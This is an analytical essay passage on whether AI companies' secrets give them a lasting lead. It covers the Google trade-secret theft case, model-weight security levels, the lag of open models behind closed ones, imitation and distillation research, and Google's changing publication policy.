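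In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place. He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, as economic espionage requires, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding's known dealings were mostly with Chinese companies, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. He had also applied to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, but the judge found the evidence as a whole insufficient. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc,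 disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. The maximum prison sentence was ten years on each remaining count. Anthony Levandowski, who took secrets from Google's self-driving car programme and later worked for Uber, received 18 months after pleading guilty to a single count, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Ding is appealing, according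 to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with a Beijing investment firm and three of its affiliates, barring Americans from buying significant stakes in any of them, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

Those who think secrecy is hopeless can point to how easy Ding's theft was. He was not a master spy, yet Google, which has some of the best security engineers in the world, found out only because he advertised. It might never have discovered a more discreet thief. Ding's sentence may also be too light to deter someone who hopes to become rich.

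Yet Ding's case counts against Sernau's inference about people. Ding had worked on these systems for years, so if researchers carried everything in their heads, he would not have needed 2,000 pages. Prosecutors said the files let him "skip huge parts of the design process", and one told the jury that Ding wanted more than his own knowledge and experience could get him. The xAI engineers who allegedly copied source code as they left also seem to have thought that memory was not enough. Some of what an AI company knows is too detailed to remember, and the company can guard that part.

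Google had not guarded the files very closely. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. They argued that Google had therefore not taken the reasonable steps the law requires, but the jury evidently disagreed. Precautions can be reasonable in law and still fail. The case shows that loose protection fails, but it is not evidence about strict protection. It also doesn't show that the theft hurt Google. The defence said that Ding never used, transferred or sold the documents. Even with a complete set of plans, he would still have needed the chips, money and engineers to build a supercomputer.

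### Weights and who could steal them

Researchers take their know-how with them when they change jobs, but nobody can memorize a large model's weights, so hiring Shazeer did not give OpenAI the weights of Gemini. The largest Google model that Sernau mentioned had 540 billion parameters, which take up a little over a terabyte at two bytes each. A departing employee with the right access could still steal a file that size on a small portable drive, but a company can watch for, slow down or block such a large transfer.

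How well a company has to protect its weights depends on who wants them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND identified 38 ways an attacker might get hold of a model and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
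| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

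Many of RAND's recommendations are mundane, such as keeping few copies of the weights, limiting who can access them, and planning for possible theft by employees. RAND thought companies could not yet reach level 5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

The leading companies have promised less than that. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had put its ASL-3 standard into force, which caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights and requires more than one person to approve access. Anthropic meant the standard to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders who already had access to the systems that process the weights. It therefore claimed less protection against insiders than RAND's level 3 would demand. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommends RAND levels 2 to 4,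 depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are, but these are targets and not a report of what Google has achieved. OpenAI's framework lists kinds of controls without placing them on RAND's scale. None of these documents claims that the company could withstand a determined effort by a major state, which is consistent with Aschenbrenner's pessimism on this point.

Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, stated that no theft of a leading model's weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. LLaMA does not count because Meta had given the file to outsiders. The prominent cases of 2026 involve other material. Ding took infrastructure documents, and xAI complained about source code. In October, prosecutors accused a former engineer on OpenAI's product team of hiding a recording device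 in an executive conference room, and a court kept him in custody after they cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The accusation is unproven and concerns conversations.

A theft could be missing from the public record because nobody detected it or because the company that discovered it kept quiet. Thefts by hobbyists or criminals would probably have surfaced by now, since hobbyists tend to share what they take, as they did with LLaMA within a week, and criminals would want to sell the model or demand a ransom. An intelligence service would use the model in secret. The lack of known thefts is therefore fair evidence that companies have kept their weights from the attackers in RAND's lower levels, but almost no evidence that they have kept them from states.

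## Whether outside research makes the secrets worthless

A company could keep all its researchers and protect all its files, and still lose its advantage if outsiders worked out the same methods. Sernau expected this to happen, and he also thought free models would make Google's control over the use of AI pointless. His evidence for both was the many small models people had built from LLaMA.

### What the cheap models showed

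One technique behind that wave was LoRA, which keeps a model's large tables of numbers fixed and trains only thin ones that modify them. A layer with the fixed table W computes with W + BA, where B and A are the thin tables and the length of their shorter side is called the rank. At rank 8, adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 table requires training 256 times fewer numbers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) used a lower rank for GPT-3 and changed only some of the tables, which shrank the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

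However, the method only works if W is already good. A change of rank 8 can alter what the layer does in only eight independent directions. That may be enough to turn a model that knows English into one that answers questions helpfully. But if W were random numbers, W + BA would still be almost entirely random. The memory needed to train GPT-3 fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, a much smaller reduction than in file size, because the computer still had to hold the whole original model.

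Sernau expected fine-tunings to accumulate, since many low-rank changes can add up to one of full rank. That is true, but reaching the full rank of 4,096 takes at least 512 changes of rank 8. Those 512 changes contain 33.6 million numbers, twice as many as the original table, so LoRA saves nothing if a model has to change that much.

The training costs in *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS's announcement of that model, show how much of the work Meta had already done. The Vicuna team trained the model for a day on eight AI chips, or 192 chip-hours, for about $300. Meta had used 135,000 chip-hours, about 700 times as many, to train the version of LLaMA they started from. At the same hourly price, that would have cost roughly $210,000, excluding failed experiments and salaries.

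It was also doubtful that these models nearly equalled ChatGPT. LMSYS had GPT-4 grade the answers to 80 questions, but called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics. Sernau preferred the Berkeley test reported in *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023), in which about 100 online workers compared answers to 180 real user queries. The Koala team removed programming questions because the workers could not judge them reliably. Both tests were therefore weakest on the subjects where wrong answers are hardest to spot. The team suspected that small models learn the confident style of large ones before they learn to be as accurate.

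The whole Koala team and one colleague soon tested that suspicion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023). The paper cited the published memo as an example of a growing belief that closed models would soon have no advantage. The researchers fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, and the results looked good at first. Raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

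The imitators did much worse on a test of factual questions. LLaMA scored 20 before any imitation training, and ChatGPT scored 31. After training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations, LLaMA picked up ChatGPT's style, including how often it used lists, but its score fell to 15. When the team instead trained LLaMA on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples that resembled the test questions, it scored 27.

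Gudibande and colleagues concluded that it is easy to copy a narrow skill by imitation but not broad ability, and that improving the base model helps far more than further imitation. They thought companies could protect an advantage by training powerful base models, while companies that only fine-tuned someone else's model were more vulnerable. Their findings weaken the evidence Sernau had in 2023, but not necessarily his prediction, since outsiders might train good base models of their own.

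### How far behind open models are

Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download in July 2023, and Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek later released strong models too (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). But these companies had expensive computers. Sernau had written that experimenting now required only "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop", which was never enough to train a leading model.

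Three years later, the newsletter that published the memo ran *Are Open Models Catching Up?* by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026). They divided the history of language models into three periods and measured how long open models took to match an early closed model in each. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out in March 2023, and no open model passed it on their tests until July 2024, about 17 months later. Catching up took 8.5 months for models that reason at length and 4.8 months for agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. They concluded that "Nothing stays secret forever" and that the time to catch up halves with each period.

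Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the last depends on the choice of closed model. The 4.8-month figure is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it.

The research group Epoch AI found a shorter lag but no narrowing. It estimated that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months from January to May 2026. Its method favors open models because it counts one as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also thinks it may be understating the gap, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and closed companies sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis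 of 17 tests, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones, and found that the gap had been smallest around January 2025.

Open models have therefore stayed within about a year of the leaders, much closer than Aschenbrenner expected when he forecast a widening gap. But they have not eclipsed closed models, though Sernau said they eventually would. Cloutier and colleagues report that Moonshot's open Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests than Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5, yet they still prefer Fable for their own work.

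### A secret method matched within months

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, and published its weights and an account of how it worked.

DeepSeek's method relies on problems whose answers a program can check, so nobody has to write out the right reasoning for the model to copy. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, the program scores each, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. If two out of eight answers are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so training strengthens whatever led to the two correct answers and weakens whatever led to the other six.

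R1 was still 12 points behind o1 in Cloutier and colleagues' tests, and DeepSeek closed that gap with a revised version in May. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took only about a tenth of the computing power of o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

This is good evidence for Sernau's claim that outsiders would find the same things. As far as anyone has shown, it didn't depend on a researcher leaving OpenAI. But the method was not a complete secret. OpenAI had published a related paper, and by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models think for longer. A company can't sell a model without revealing what it can do, even if it hides how the model works, so the release of o1 showed everyone that the approach worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. It also cites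 AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months from limited public information.

Epoch doubts that such copying lets smaller companies catch up completely. They still have to run their own experiments and then train a model, which may take three months, while the leaders keep improving. The leaders can also copy smaller companies, especially those that publish their work, as Mostaque argued in 2023.

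### Distillation

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by paying to use it and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The competitor doesn't learn the method behind the original, but it doesn't have to hire anyone or steal any weights. Sernau mentioned an example, Vicuna, whose developers collected ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, but he did not use it in his argument about secrecy.

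OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of doing it with Claude. Google complained that someone had prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to extract its abilities, according to Fast Company Middle East. These are the companies' allegations against competitors, and they do not establish how much of any rival model's ability came from copying.

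Distillation works better than it did in 2023. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6%, though the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored only 28.9%. The larger models started from a much better base model than LLaMA, which fits Gudibande and colleagues' finding that the base model is important. Epoch says that about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. It guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

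A company can defend itself against distillation by closing suspicious accounts, hiding the model's reasoning steps or selling its best models only to selected customers, but each of these makes the product less useful or reduces sales. Even so, distillation shortens a company's lead more than it eliminates it, because nobody can start copying a model until customers have access to it, and distillation alone will rarely produce a better model than the original.

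### Control over use

Sernau called Google's control over how people use AI "a fiction" because they could use free models instead. He was right about anything the free models can do, since users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, but wrong about what only the leading closed models can do, which includes some of the most dangerous abilities.

The lag between open and closed models is best measured in hacking. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave the lag as six to seven months. The same page reports that the open model GLM-5.3 turned certain published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the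 browser, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

A closed company can therefore restrict a dangerous ability for perhaps half a year. Software makers can use that time to find and fix flaws, and if they don't, the delay achieves little. Even a temporary delay can be useful, but Sernau treated control as worthless because it could not last.

### What a lead of some months is worth

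An advantage of a few months can be enough to support a business. Sernau had asked who would pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good. Research that Björkegren cites found that customers could use open models at prices 70% to 90% lower than equally capable closed ones. Many people still paid for closed models because the open ones were not quite as good for their purposes. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue since it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025.

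Nathan Lambert argues in his newsletter Interconnects that open models make a task very cheap once they can do it, but by then the best closed models can do more valuable tasks, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". Epoch AI estimates that the best scores have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as they did before, so a month's lead now means a larger difference in scores.

Björkegren compared how financial markets reacted to 23 open and 24 closed AI model releases. Long-term US government bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Investors may therefore expect the two kinds of AI to affect the economy differently. But the reaction did not depend noticeably on how far a model was from the frontier, so the result provides little evidence about the value of being a few months ahead.

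It is harder to tell how much of a lead comes from secret methods. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do, although computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for research. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures from Kaplan's article that illustrate the effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text about equally well after the first stage of training, but o1 scored 142.5 on an index of ability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning after the first stage had made more difference than a better base model.

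Yet even an enormously valuable method may not give its inventor much of an advantage if everybody has it half a year later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result about sixfold each year. At that rate, a four-month lead in methods is equivalent to having about 1.8 times as much computing power (6^(4/12)), and a ten-month lead to having about 4.5 times as much. Aschenbrenner's figure was 10 to 100 times, but he assumed leads of two to four years, which nobody seems to have had.

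Even these smaller numbers probably overstate the effect of secrecy, because the companies behind open models also have far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu (the maker of the GLM models) combined. On the other hand, distillation may hide part of the leaders' advantage in methods, and the calculation leaves out unreleased models.

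The companies behave as if their secrets matter. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study how far AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Redacting information is easy for a company, so this doesn't prove that the information was valuable. But if the leading companies' models increasingly help to build their successors, a short lead could grow, and a secret that gives a company a few months' lead would matter more than it has so far.

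### What Google did

Google had already begun to publish less when Sernau wrote the memo. In February 2023 Jeff Dean told the research staff to share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. The Washington Post reported this on 4 May, the day the memo came out, and Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* excerpts the story. Dean's group had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, and he said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading them.

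Dean and Sernau explained the same problem differently. Withholding papers would change little if OpenAI learned mainly from departing researchers, but if it learned mainly from papers, Google could stop giving its methods away. OpenAI probably learned from both to some extent, and papers also reach companies that cannot afford to hire their authors.

Google later tightened the rules again. By April 2025 its AI division had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Six months is close to the lag between open and closed models, so the embargo may be long enough to protect most of a method's commercial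 value.

Google followed Sernau's most cautious advice and published the weights of small models. Its Gemma family is open, and Epoch's data include a version with 31 billion parameters from April 2026. Its most capable models, the Gemini Pro series, have stayed closed. Google did not follow the rest of his advice. It kept training giant models and competing with OpenAI, and it became more secretive about research.

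That has neither ruined Google nor given it a secure lead. *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026) recalls that Gemini 3.1 Pro topped a prominent ranking in February 2026, but that its planned successor, due in June, had not appeared by late September. The Gemini app still passed a billion monthly users in August, and Google's cloud revenue grew by 82% in a year, helped by renting out its own AI chips. Anthropic, a direct competitor, has reportedly committed $200 billion over five years to Google's cloud and chips. By December Google had released Gemini 4 and was again among the makers of the strongest models. The reports Dias cites blame Google's weakness in coding that summer on scarce chips and internal disputes, not the loss of secrets.
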